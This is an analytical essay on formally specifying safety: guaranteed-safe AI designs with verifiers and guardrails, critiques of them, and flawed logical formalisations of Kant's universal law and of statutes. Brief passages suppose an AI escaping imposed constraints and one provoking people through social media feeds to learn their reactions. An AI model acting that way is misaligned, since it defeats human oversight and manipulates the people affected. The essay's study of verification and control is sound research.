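The town's panel could not agree on what the nurse owed to other people on the road. A proof about her car might avoid that question if it covered something less contested, such as whether the brakes work. Some researchers hope to prove AI systems safe in a similar way, without formally defining human values. They disagree about how much of the meaning of "safe" such a proof can leave out.

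### Marking off what must not happen

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed building powerful AI systems that provably meet requirements set by humans, and argued that no other path guarantees control of them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the 2024 paper that offers a formal definition of harm as a starting point, describes a general design with three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen if the AI gave a particular output.
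- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks, relative to the world model, that the AI meets the specification, or puts a limit on the probability that it fails.

The AI's outputs have to pass the verifier before they can affect the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the design by one of the 2024 paper's co-authors, argues that the specification only has to define the states a system must not enter in one particular context, not human preferences as a whole. Engineers can specify good performance separately.

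Suppose a company lets an AI run a region's electricity grid and writes this specification:

*SafeGrid(s) holds if, in state s, no cable carries more than its rated current and every hospital has power.*

Neither clause needs a theory of value, and hardly anyone would object to either. But somebody's values determined the list, and a man who depends on a ventilator at home would want his street on it too. The AI could also satisfy SafeGrid while cutting off the same poor district every winter evening. SafeGrid is a necessary condition for running the grid safely, so a proof that the AI always satisfies it rules out some disasters but does not show the AI is safe.

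The defence recommends the approach for power grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because ordinary language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety seems out of reach. The approach avoids defining human values mainly by staying in areas where the worst outcomes are easy to describe.

The same defence describes an arrangement that seems to need even less. A clever but unproven controller runs the system, with a simple, cautious one as backup. The verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still return the system to a safe state. This makes the proof much easier, but someone still has to define which states are safe.

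### Whether moving the problem helps

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular software-testing library, objected that the three-part design only moves the problem, because anyone who doubted that the AI was safe now has to be convinced that the world model matches the world and that the verification is sound. He would rather people listed the dangers and asked directly why each one would or wouldn't happen.

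Avoiding a definition of human values moves the checking problem, but the new problem can be easier. Lawyers who disagree about the right reading of FERPA can still agree that no reasonable reading is stricter than a given formula. For the power grid, the new questions are whether the cable ratings and the model of current flow are correct, and engineers routinely answer such questions. For DNA synthesis, the new question is harder. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesis machines to run only with a proof that the product is safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds thought would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

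Andrew Dickson, another critic, made a broader point using the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified software for the lander, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis that he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even a perfect proof about the code would leave the other four fifths. Dickson also argued that a model needs data about its starting conditions that nobody can collect. He thought that to predict precisely what a new virus would do to someone, researchers would have to simulate the virus and a whole human body.

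The co-author defends the view by arguing that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Likewise, nobody needs to simulate a body to show that a virus can't infect people. It would be enough to check every protein the virus codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells, and to find no pair that lets the virus in. The check would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which the co-author accepts as a drawback.

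This is a one-sided predicate, and a good answer to Dickson if someone can build a sound model of how the proteins interact. According to the defence, the wider scheme it builds on this check is too hard for current capabilities. But passing the check shows only that a virus "cannot infect people", and the machine's owner wanted "safe for humans". A virus that destroys the world's wheat would pass the check but would not be safe for humans.

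Omohundro gave Dickson a different reply, that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems because engineers can design new ones to be provably safe. Verified software shows that this can work. Supporters of the programme also deny claiming that formal methods can find the right rules for any safety property someone might want. They say that if a system really guarantees a property, a formal proof of that guarantee exists, and that making the proof explicit has many benefits. This is reasonable once someone has stated the property, but the stated property may leave out something important, since a grid can guarantee SafeGrid while the poor district has no power.

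Dickson also asked how anyone would know that the machine in front of her is the one described in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden back door. The defence proposes cryptographic methods for tying a proof to a particular system, and says people would also need hardware they could trust. The match between machine and proof is another part of the trusted base, but whether it holds is a question of fact, unlike the meaning of "safe".

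### The trouble with specifying people

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who builds systems together with machine-checked proofs about them, argued in 2026 that the top-level specification of a safe AI might not need to mention humans. One of his reasons is that complex specifications pose the biggest risk, which he says is well known among people who use formal methods. A complex specification tends to make the program complex, and then the proof, because the proof has to refer to both. If any two requirements can interact, the proof may need a separate case for each pair, which means 45 cases for 10 requirements and 4,950 for 100. Chlipala compares humans to an old software system that nobody designed to be understood, and he considers that the worst thing to put into a specification that has to be right.

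Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already described stranger difficulties. Suppose a researcher records everything a woman does and defines her as the shortest program that reproduces the record. If the universe follows simple deterministic laws, that program might be a simulation of the whole universe, which would tell the researcher nothing about the woman in particular. It would be worse if somebody with far more computing power were simulating her, because they could change her surroundings without her noticing and so control what goes into the record.

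These hazards matter less to an engineer today than Chlipala's 4,950 cases, because nobody can compute the shortest program. But they illustrate how a definition can fit every observation of a person and still define something else.

An alternative is to specify how to work out the right goal without stating the goal itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this indirect normativity. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) gave what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. Chlipala also worries that any system that has to learn what people want might, before it has finished learning, provoke people through their social media feeds just to see how they react.

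### Taking a specification out of the trusted base

Chlipala's remedy is to prove properties of a larger system. In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, he describes a lightbulb that people control over the Internet. His team proved all its digital parts correct as a unit, including the program, the compiler and the processor.

A program and its compiler both rely on a specification of the programming language, which can be as long as a book. Mistakes in it can be dangerous. Suppose a program tries to read the 101st item in a list of 100. The programmer believes the language returns a harmless default value. The compiler's author believes the language leaves this case undefined, so the compiler may do anything, including removing a safety check later in the program. Each could have a valid proof based on their own version of the language.

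A single proof about the whole lightbulb would expose the disagreement. Let *H* be the description of the hardware, *L* the specification of the language, and *T* the claim that the bulb obeys its owner's commands. The first part of the proof shows that *H* implies *L*, and the second shows that *L* implies *T*. Together they show that *H* implies *T*, a statement that doesn't mention *L*. The first part fails if *L* guarantees more than the compiler and processor deliver, and the second fails if *L* guarantees too little for the program to work. Any other mistake in *L* makes no difference to the bulb. A reviewer therefore has to read *H* and *T* but not the book-length *L*, which is no longer part of the trusted base.

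This argument is sound, and it can remove the need for a definition. Programmers want a language to be memory-safe, which roughly means that one part of a program can't interfere with another part's data. Chlipala says this property is hard to define, but its real value is that it lets people prove things about each part separately. If they can do that, they have what they wanted from memory safety without having to define it.

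He suggests that human values could disappear from the specification in the same way. An AI might build detailed models of people because the models help it reach some ultimate goal. Its designers would then have to review the goal but not the models.

However, people want a programming language only as a means to something else, while most want an AI to respect human values for their own sake. Suppose the city gives up on NoHarm and instead proves that its program keeps the insurance payouts for roadworks below a fixed sum. The program may need a model of what hurts people, but nobody has to review that model. Since the baker has no insurance against street closures, the model can be completely wrong about her without affecting the payouts, and the proof will still succeed. Mistakes that don't affect *T* are harmless in the lightbulb example because *T* is what the owner wanted. They are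 harmless for the city only if it cares about nothing but insurance payouts. Chlipala acknowledges that getting the top-level specification right will remain a challenge.

### A rule that finds people without naming them

In his follow-up, *An anthropic principle for formulations of AI alignment*, he tries to give an example for the narrower question of which beings an AI should serve. His rule is to look for units that compute in a well-integrated way above a certain scale, and always choose the largest.

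The scale comes from an argument about which beings could face the problem of aligning AI. A society needs a certain amount of computing power to think about the problem at all, and with a little more it can build AI that improves itself, which makes the problem look very different. Evolution is slow compared with engineering, so any naturally evolved beings who face the problem should have roughly the same capacity as we do. One test Chlipala sets, which he calls almost too obvious to state, is that the rule should currently pick out people.

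| Candidate | What the rule does | What Chlipala wants |
|---|---|---|
| An adult | counts her | count her |
| One half of her brain | leaves it out, because the whole brain is a larger unit | leave it out |
| A corporation | leaves it out, because its members often work at cross purposes | leave it out |
| A young child | may leave the child out, because the brain is still developing | count the child |
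| A leading supercomputer | may count it, since one can do about 1,000 times as many operations a second as a brain | probably leave it out |

For the child, he suggests either lowering the scale or counting anyone who will predictably grow past it. But in most cases an embryo will also predictably grow past it, so the second option would take a side in the abortion dispute, even though the formula contains no moral words.

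Chlipala's rule still has to capture a target notion, which is now something like "a being whose interests count". He tests each version of the rule against his own judgement about which beings those are, and changes the rule when it conflicts with his judgement about children. This is still progress if "who counts" is easier to define than "what people value", and he may well be right that it is.

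The rule also doesn't settle what the AI should do for the beings it finds. Chlipala suggests that a powerful AI might work out what they want from first principles, or might follow a rule of noninterference, measured by how much its actions disturb statistical patterns in them. Under the second rule, an AI would be interfering if it removed a man's inflamed appendix but not if it watched him drown. Rejecting that result requires knowing what people value.

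### A theorem about dangerous predictors

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the problem by building a system with no goals of its own. Their Predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed set of data, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers.

A guardrail checks each answer before releasing it. It compares the odds of harm (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm) if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent. If answering raises the natural logarithm of the odds by more than a threshold, α, the guardrail withholds the answer. For example, suppose the probability of harm is 1 in 1,000 if the system stays silent. If α is 2.3, the odds may rise about tenfold, so the guardrail allows any answer that keeps the probability below about 1 in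 100.

The safety predicate applies to the Predictor as a whole. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would cause a harmful event, *H*, with a probability above a second threshold, which depends on a parameter called *A*<sub>safe</sub>. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most

*C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>

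Both quantities are defined by sorting all possible Predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share is one in a billion and training can multiply it by at most 1,000, the probability that the trained Predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million.

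The theorem does not show that either number is small. Bengio and colleagues argue separately that both are, because a Predictor could bring about *H* only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They consider this very unlikely to happen by chance, and nothing in the training rewards it. Someone who thinks that capable systems tend to develop goals anyway will expect a large *C*<sub>bad</sub>, and the proof gives no reason to reject that view.

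Bengio and colleagues are unusually clear about what their predicate leaves out:

- harm from honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power
- misuse by people
- hostile inputs that trick the system
- agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor
- several Predictors that interact
- data or starting assumptions that somebody has rigged

The predicate also measures harm by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available data. If nothing in the data suggests that a new solvent is poisonous, a Predictor that recommends it doesn't count as dangerous, even if the solvent kills many people.

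This gives "dangerous" a much narrower meaning than usual. A reader would probably misunderstand the theorem without also reading the exclusions, which make it fairly clear what the theorem guarantees.

The theorem takes *H* as given, so it does not determine which events are harmful. The Predictor can't be relied on to decide this either. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument for its accuracy to statements that are definitely true or false, and say that nothing guarantees it would converge on the moral truth. To ask how likely a street closure is to harm the baker, the city would first have to define harm as something like "costing her more than a tenth of her income", and it would have to validate that definition.

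### Rights in place of values

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, want to base safety on Gewirth's principle that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. They think people disagree too much for human values to be a well-defined target. They also doubt that values shaped by human life suit an AI, since a ban on murder may not be central for a being that can restart from a copy. They expect an AI to escape imposed constraints as it improves, but they expect its reasoning only to get better. If Gewirth was right that agents contradict themselves by denying these rights to others, a sufficiently rational AI would respect those rights.

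Kornai and colleagues describe much of this as a research plan. In the first experiments, the AI systems would act only through theorem provers and output only verified proofs, so they couldn't do anything physical. Their tasks would start with simple manipulations of formulas and end with moral reasoning. The hardest problems have no agreed answer. In one, two wealthy parents are choosing a school for their child. One wants the best private school that money can buy, and the other believes in free public education. If they compromise, they pay for a shoddy private school that neither wants. Kornai and colleagues don't require an AI to solve such problems, but they want it to be able to reason about them or explain its thinking.

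The plan depends on validation at least as much as the proposals it is meant to replace do. Kornai and colleagues rely on Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's formal version of Gewirth's argument. Its published axioms imply that everyone has a right to freedom and well-being, but also a right to *lack* them. An AI that reasoned perfectly from those axioms would accept both rights, and making an AI more rational would only help it reach the same conclusions faster. To correct the axioms, somebody has to compare a formula with what "good" means.

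A proof about the right to well-being also needs definitions of words such as "pain" and "injury". Kornai and colleagues suggest using a set of formal dictionary entries, in which pain is a bad sensation caused by injury, and injury is damage to a body. For a machine, they say, a voltage outside certain bounds might then count as pain. But someone has chosen that measurement to stand for injury, and the proof can't show whether a voltage outside those bounds makes the machine worse off.

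They also give a small example of how hard it is to check even a simple request. They asked ChatGPT for a program that deletes every file in one folder that also appears in a second folder. They call the result correct, but rightly point out that it would delete everything if a careless user named the same folder twice. However, the program also fails when the folders are different, because it compares file names with the folder's name attached. It looks for "old/report.txt" in a list that contains "new/report.txt", finds no match and deletes nothing. Trying to prove that the program does what the request says would have exposed this bug, but not the problem with naming the same folder twice, because deleting everything is then what the user asked for.

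## Kant's universal law written as a formula twice

Gewirth's principle has few defenders, but the moral test that Immanuel Kant proposed in 1785 has many. Two researchers have each written Kant's test as a logical formula and tried it on cases that Kantians mostly agree about, such as false promises and murder. Both formulas gave the expected answers, but both contain mistakes that these cases did not reveal.

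### What Kant's test asks

Kant thought that the supreme principle of morality binds all rational agents, whatever they want, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains. In its best-known version, the Formula of Universal Law, he tells people to act only on a maxim that they could also will to be a universal law. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Universalism in ethics* (1998), he claimed to derive every duty from this one principle.

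A maxim is the principle a person takes herself to be acting on. Suppose Karli wants to travel and thinks, "When I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy money." To apply Kant's test, she imagines that everyone acts on this maxim and checks whether she can will that world and her own act together without contradiction, regardless of whether she would enjoy living there.

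Philosophers disagree about what counts as a contradiction. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) distinguishes three readings. On the logical reading, the act becomes impossible once everyone does it. On the teleological reading, universal practice conflicts with purposes that rational agents have by nature, such as happiness. On the practical reading, which Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard defend, universal practice defeats the agent's purpose in acting.

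| Reading | False promise to get money | Murder of a rival for a job |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Prohibits it, because promising would die out and nobody could make a promise, true or false | Does not prohibit it, because people can kill each other however common killing becomes |
| Teleological | Prohibits it, if promises have a natural purpose such as creating trust | Prohibits it, if people have a natural purpose such as happiness |
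| Practical | Prohibits it, because no lender would believe her | Prohibits it, because somebody would murder her for the same job |

Karli's false promise fails on all three readings, so it can't show which of them a formula expresses. Murder distinguishes the logical reading from the other two. Singh and Olson chose the practical reading, which deals with murder without a theory of natural purposes, but its result depends on what the murderer wants. A man who poisons an enemy out of revenge, and doesn't mind dying for it, may still get what he wants in a world where everyone takes revenge.

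### Singh's definitions and tests

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, wrote the practical reading in Isabelle. She started from Carmo and Jones's logic of obligation, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had used for Gewirth, and added these definitions:

- A maxim is a triple (*C*, *A*, *G*), which means "in circumstances *C*, do *A* for the goal *G*".
- A person *s* wills the maxim if *C* → *A*(*s*) in every possible world, so that she does *A* whenever *C* holds.
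- The maxim is effective for *s* if she wills it exactly when *G* is true.
- The maxim is not universalizable for *s* if, in every world, "everyone wills it" implies "it is not effective for *s*".
- The maxim is well formed for *s* if ¬(*C* → *G*) and ¬(*C* → *A*(*s*)) hold in every world.

Her version of the Formula of Universal Law is one new axiom, under which a person must not act on a maxim that is well formed but not universalizable for that person.

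Singh added the last definition because, without it, the axiom contradicted the underlying logic. She wanted to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". She regards this as a small philosophical discovery, since such a principle can't guide action.

Singh wrote eight tests of how faithful a formalisation is to Kant and ran them on three systems. Carmo and Jones's logic with nothing added passed none. Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation, which makes whatever is permissible for one person permissible for everyone, passed two. Her own system passed all eight.

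The two tests that Kroy's formula passed require that it be stronger than the logic it starts from and that an obligation on one person be an obligation on everyone. Two more require that obligations never contradict each other, and that a duty to do *A* and *B* be the same as a duty to do *A* and a duty to do *B*. Singh proves that the second of these implies the first. Another test checks whether the system judges maxims and not bare acts. The remaining three check whether it can prohibit acts that can't be universalized, acts that rely on a convention (such as promising falsely), and natural acts (such as killing).

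Singh checked her formula against the tests as she wrote it, which is a sensible way to find mistakes. It scored eight out of eight partly because she kept working on it until it passed, whereas Kroy never saw the tests.

### Taking "well formed" literally

In ordinary logic, *C* → *G* is false only if *C* is true and *G* is false. Under the printed definitions, a maxim is therefore well formed for a person only if, in every possible world, the circumstances hold, the goal fails and she does not do the act. Singh doesn't mention this consequence.

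The maxim "When it rains, I will take an umbrella to stay dry" is well formed only if it rains in every possible world and the speaker never takes an umbrella and never stays dry. She then doesn't will the maxim in any world, so there is no world in which everyone wills it. The maxim therefore vacuously meets the condition for not being universalizable, which begins "if everyone wills it", and the axiom prohibits taking the umbrella.

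The argument uses nothing about rain, so the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim, good or bad. An ordinary maxim, one that people act on in some possible worlds but not in others, isn't well formed, so the axiom doesn't apply to it.

This would be a quibble about notation if the Isabelle code said something milder than the printed definitions, but the printed proof that lying is wrong suggests that it doesn't. Singh starts with five assumptions:

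1. *m* is a maxim.
2. *m* is well formed for everybody in every world.
3. *m* is a lie, meaning that its act is to utter a falsehood and its goal requires somebody to believe it.
4. If everyone utters a falsehood, nobody believes it.
5. The circumstances hold in every world.

The first step of the proof cites assumptions 1, 2 and 5. The second, which concludes that *m* is not universalizable, cites 1 and 2, and the last cites 2 and the axiom. No step cites assumption 3 or 4. The proof therefore never uses the fact that the maxim is about lying, or what lying does to trust, and the same steps would also prove that nobody may tell the truth.

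Singh also proved two permissions, which should have exposed the problem. One is that joking is permissible, since a joke can amuse people who don't believe it. Like the lemma about lying, this lemma assumes that the maxim is well formed in every world, so the axiom prohibits the joke. Isabelle also accepted a proof that the joke is permissible. Nothing can be both, and the axioms are consistent because Nitpick had found a model of them, so no maxim can meet all the lemma's assumptions and the lemma is vacuously true.

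The clash probably comes from the definition of a joke, which says that the goal must not require anybody to believe the falsehood. The paper gives this definition only in words. If "the goal requires belief" means that somebody believes the falsehood in every world where the goal holds, then a goal that holds in no world trivially requires belief, and no well-formed maxim can be a joke. This explanation fits the printed proof, which cites no rule about obligation. A permission can't follow from facts that never mention obligation unless those facts contradict each other.

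The other permission concerns the murderer at the door, who asks where his victim is hiding. Critics of Kant say that his formula forbids lying even here. As *Kantian Maxims and Lying* explains, Korsgaard assumes that the murderer doesn't expect you to know his plans and is trying to deceive you, so you are lying to a liar. Singh proves that this lie is permissible, but she again assumes that your maxim is well formed in every world. The axiom prohibits every such maxim, so this lemma is vacuous too.

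The eight tests could not have caught any of this. Three of them check whether the system can prohibit something, and a rule that prohibits everything it covers easily passes those three. None of the eight checks whether the system permits anything. The test for contradictory obligations might have helped, because a rule that prohibits everything would normally prohibit both an act and its omission. But a maxim of doing the act is well formed only if the agent never does it, and a maxim of omitting it only if she always does it, so the axiom never covers both maxims.

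### A repair, and what it leaves

Singh's words describe a much weaker condition than her formula. She wants the circumstances not to guarantee the act or the goal. For that, it is enough that in one possible world the circumstances hold and the agent doesn't act, and that in one they hold and the goal fails. Willing then has to be judged one world at a time, as Singh's proof scripts already do. Four possible worlds show how the repaired formula treats Karli:

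| World | Is Karli short of cash? | Who promises falsely? | Does Karli get easy money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | nobody | no |
| 2 | yes | only Karli | yes |
| 3 | yes | everybody | no, because no lender believes her |
| 4 | no | nobody | yes, she inherits a house |

Under the printed definition, Karli's maxim isn't well formed, because the goal succeeds in world 2. Under the repaired definition it is, because of world 1. The formula must also exclude world 4, where the circumstances don't hold. Nobody there breaks the rule "if Karli is short of cash, promise falsely", so everyone wills it vacuously, and since Karli gets her money, the false promise would count as universalizable. Among the worlds where the circumstances hold, everyone wills the maxim only in world 3, where she gets nothing. The formula therefore prohibits the false promise, and the reason is now that universal lying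 destroys trust. For a joke, the last column would record whether people are amused, which they could be in world 3, so the formula does not prohibit joking.

The repaired axiom is consistent with Carmo and Jones's logic, at least if a prohibition is read as a duty not to do the act in the circumstances. Both hold in a model where everything compatible with the circumstances is obligatory, though that would be an absurd morality.

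The repaired axiom still can't prove that jokes are permissible. It gives a sufficient condition for prohibition, and permission would need a second axiom for the maxims that pass. There are other gaps between the formula and Kant's test:

- The act in Singh's maxim is a formula about any person, but the circumstances and the goal are fixed facts about the world. If Karli's maxim is "When I am thirsty, I will drink from the village well", the universal version has the whole village drinking whenever Karli is thirsty. The well runs dry, and the formula prohibits her from drinking.
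- The formula prohibits maxims that never work anyway. Someone who rubs an old lamp to summon a genie is foolish, but he does nothing wrong, and universal lamp-rubbing makes no difference to his chances. The formula needs a further condition that the maxim works when he alone acts on it.
- A person who is never short of cash wills Karli's maxim, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. She wills the opposite maxim too.

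The last gap is more fundamental than the others. *Formalizing Kant's Rules* (2020) argues that a Kantian rule is something like a conditional command, which tells a person what to do and has no truth value, rather than a conditional statement about what is true when certain conditions hold. If that is right, no adjustment of *C* → *A*(*s*) will make it represent willing, although the formula might still give the right verdict on many maxims.

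### Olson's logic

Olson credits Singh with an earlier formalisation of the practical reading but wanted to capture why an ineffective maxim involves a contradiction. Olson's logic has operators for causing, for willing, and for acting for a purpose. For(*d*, *p*) means that someone does *d* in order to achieve *p*. Apart from ordinary logic, the system has six rules:

- **R1.** From Causes(*d*, *p*), infer *d* → *p*.
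- **R2.** From Wills(*a*, *p*), infer ¬Wills(*a*, ¬*p*).
- **R3.** From *p* → *q*, infer Wills(*a*, *p*) → Wills(*a*, *q*).
- **R4.** Willing anything has preconditions. The one Olson uses is that the agent is alive.
- **R5.** From For(*d*, *p*), infer *d*, and also that the person who does *d* wills *p*.
- **R6.** From For(*d*, *p*), infer Causes(*d*, *p*).

Olson universalizes a maxim by replacing the names in it. The agent and anyone named in the purpose become "everyone", and anyone named only in the act becomes "someone". Karli's maxim of making a false promise to Jan to get travel money becomes "everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone". A maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows from the background facts together with the agent's willing both the maxim and its universal version.

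For the false promise, Olson uses three background facts. (B1) Someone other than Karli wants travel money. (B2) Promising gets a person money only if the other person believes the promise. (B3) People believe promises only if nobody makes a false one. The proof then runs:

1. Karli wills the universal law. Since somebody else wants travel money, that law has somebody making a false promise, so by R3 Karli wills that somebody makes one.
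2. By B3 and R3, she wills that nobody believes promises.
3. By B2 and R3, she wills that promising does not get anyone money, and so, by R2, she does not will that her own false promise gets her money.
4. She also wills her maxim, so by R6 and R3 she wills that her false promise does get her money. This contradicts step 3.

Unlike the printed proof in Isabelle, this one depends on how lying affects trust. But B3 is false, because it implies that a single false promise, by anyone to anyone, ends all belief in promises, and people kept lending money after some borrowers had lied about repaying it. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, that "all" and "some" can't express this, and that the logic will need quantifiers such as "few" and "most".

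Olson also derives a duty to help others. Karli's maxim is never to help anyone, so that she has time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anybody. Nobody can stay alive without some help, so Karli wills that she is not alive. But by R4, she must be alive to will anything, which is a contradiction. Olson concludes that Karli must help some people.

The formula Olson derives differs from that sentence. In this logic, doing something for a purpose is obligatory if omitting it for the same purpose is impermissible. The formula therefore requires Karli to help someone *in order to have time for leisure*. Kant's duty to help has nothing to do with wanting leisure, so this is probably not the duty he had in mind.

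### Background facts and the will

Steps 1 to 3 of the false-promise proof use B1, B2 and B3 to extend what Karli wills. R3 must therefore apply to conditionals that are true only because of background facts, which makes it far too strong.

Suppose one background fact is that Karli has no travel money yet. A conditional with a true "then" part is true, so "if *p*, then Karli has no travel money" holds for every *p*. By R3, if she wills anything, she wills that she has no travel money. But if she acts on her maxim, she makes the promise (R5), the promise causes her to have money (R6), and so she has money (R1). By R3, if she wills the maxim, she also wills that she has travel money. R2 doesn't allow her to will both.

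This contradiction arises for any maxim whose purpose is not yet achieved according to the background facts, and people seldom act for purposes they have already achieved. Deriving it requires neither the universal law nor anything about promises. Olson's example of a permissible maxim is that of a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save her life. Olson says, without proof, that this maxim produces no contradiction. But if the background facts include that the patient is not yet saved, it does produce one, and the logic prohibits the operation.

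The alternative is to restrict R3 to conditionals that logic alone can prove. This removes the contradiction about the surgeon, but also the proof about Karli. Willing that somebody makes a false promise no longer commits Karli to willing that nobody believes promises, because that step needs B3. No contradiction seems to follow from the remaining rules, so her false promise would be permissible by Olson's definition.

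A better repair divides the background facts into two lists. R3 may use the first, which contains causal laws and what people want, but not the second, which contains what people have done so far and what they have. This makes sense because the world in which everyone acts on the maxim is supposed to differ from ours in what people do. B1, B2 and B3 are all on the first list, so the proof about Karli remains valid. Her lack of money is on the second, so R3 can't use it. Somebody still has to decide which list each fact goes on, and that decision becomes part of the trusted base.

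The surgeon's maxim can still fail the test. Because the purpose names the patient, the universal law is that everyone who wants that patient to live cuts into her, including her mother. If we add the reasonable causal law that an operation saves a patient only if untrained people don't cut into her, the contradiction returns. The obvious remedy is to let the maxim begin "When I am a trained surgeon". Olson knows that many philosophers include circumstances in a maxim but leaves them out for now, because they let people tailor their maxims to get the verdict they want.

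### Who describes the maxim

In Singh's example of such tailoring, a man thinks, "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." If every John Doe did this, lenders would still believe everybody else and might well believe him, so the maxim passes Kant's test although it should fail. Kant's formula doesn't define moral relevance, so it can't exclude the man's name as irrelevant. Singh leaves the matter to future work.

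The mistakes in the two formulas give some protection against John Doe. Singh's formula treats the circumstances as a fixed fact about the world, so universalizing John Doe's maxim makes everyone lie whenever that fact holds, and trust collapses. To let Karli drink from the well, the formula has to refer to each person's own circumstances, and then only the John Does lie. In Olson's formula, a narrow purpose doesn't help a liar, because under B3 one other liar is enough to destroy trust. If Olson replaces B3 with the more realistic "people believe promises as long as few are false", Karli's false promise can pass the test if the money is for a stamp fair in Malta, since hardly anyone shares that purpose. Both repairs bring the formula closer to Kant's test, but they also make the result depend more on how the maxim is described.

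Banning circumstances wouldn't help either, because a person can redescribe the act. Olson points out that a murderer also "destroys a collection of cells", and that a maxim describing the killing that way might pass. Philosophers such as Barbara Herman and O'Neill think choosing the right description takes moral judgement, and Olson concedes that the logic may reduce but not remove the need for it.

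Kantians exercise this judgement when they defend the formula. Critics say the formula forbids a man to marry a man, since there would be no more children if all men did so. Singh reports that Kantians often reply that the man's real maxim is to marry the man he loves so that they can share their lives, and that everyone could adopt this maxim. That is surely the better description. But a defender who already thinks the marriage is permissible has an obvious reason to prefer it, and the formula yields a verdict only after she has chosen a description.

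The murderer at the door is a harder example. Korsgaard argues that "lying to a murderer" fails the test if murderers come to expect it, while "lying to a liar" passes. If the murderer announces his plans honestly, he is not a liar, and she concludes that one should refuse to answer. Many people would lie to him without hesitation. They could revise the formula or their judgement, as the method of reflective equilibrium recommends, but there is no agreed verdict to test the formula against.

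Correct verdicts are better evidence for a formula if someone else described the maxims before seeing it, and if many of the maxims are permissible. Suppose a Kantian writes down 50 ordinary maxims and marks 25 as wrong and 25 as harmless. If a formaliser assumes, as Singh does in her proofs, that each maxim is well formed, the printed axiom prohibits all 50, including the 25 harmless ones. A test on only the 25 wrong maxims would not have revealed this error.

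## Encoded statutes checked against coders, lawyers and records

If anyone can check a formal predicate against an existing normative idea, it should be in law. A statute has an official text, courts can settle what it means, and officials and companies apply it to thousands of cases and record the results. No comparable source gives the right verdict on an ethical case such as the murderer at the door.

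Programmers have been turning statutes into code for about forty years, and the work is now called "rules as code". The early teams worried little about the statutes' meaning. The team that encoded the British Nationality Act in 1986 wrote that resolving its ambiguities caused "little difficulty" (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024, *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*). A team that encoded British welfare rules a year later did not treat accuracy as a critical consideration.

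Even a short provision can have several readings. Suppose a council rule says, "The fee is refundable unless the applicant withdraws." This clearly promises a refund to applicants who don't withdraw, but it is less clear that it denies one to those who do, because the council may also refund fees for hardship. Layman Allen, an American lawyer, studied such ambiguities from the 1950s. One provision he examined, on when a seller may cancel a sale, had eight possible readings. Ma and Wilson (2021) report in *The Legislative Recipe* that courts tend to adopt only one of the eight, because other sections of the statute support it. A programmer who read only the provision would have no reason to choose that reading.

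A coder encoding a statute can check her choice against what other coders wrote, a lawyer's reading of the statute, or a record of what people did under it.

### Agreement between coders

Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, tested how closely coders agree. Three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act over two weeks, each working alone for up to 7.5 hours a week. In the first week they encoded four exceptions that let people use a work without permission, for purposes such as study, parody or news reporting. At the start of the second week they met for two hours to agree on a list of key terms. They then separately encoded three sections on what copyright covers and how people infringe it.

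In Witt and colleagues' coding language, a term is a statement that can be true or false, such as "is a person", and rules connect the terms. To measure how similar two coders' work was, they divided the number of terms or rules the coders shared by the average number the two had used. They repeated the calculation after tidying the files, for example by making the tenses uniform.

| Average similarity between coders | Week 1 | Week 2 |
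|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The rise in shared terms from 4.27 to 57.64 per cent partly reflects the coders' use of a list of terms they had just written together. Rules carry more of the meaning, and the coders still shared hardly any of them before tidying. Tidying alone raised the first week's figure for terms to almost 40 per cent, so many of the early differences were in the names the coders chose rather than in how they read the law.

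The experiment also had no control group that encoded the second week's sections without holding the meeting first, so nobody knows how similar the files would have been anyway. Witt and colleagues chose different sections for each week so that growing familiarity with the text could not explain the rise in similarity, but the second week's sections may have been easier to describe in the same words. The three coders used 213 terms in the first week and 139 in the second. Witt and colleagues acknowledge that three people are too few to generalise from.

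Low similarity is sometimes harmless. One coder may write "if A or B, then C" as one rule and another as two. The measure counts these as different, although they always give the same result.

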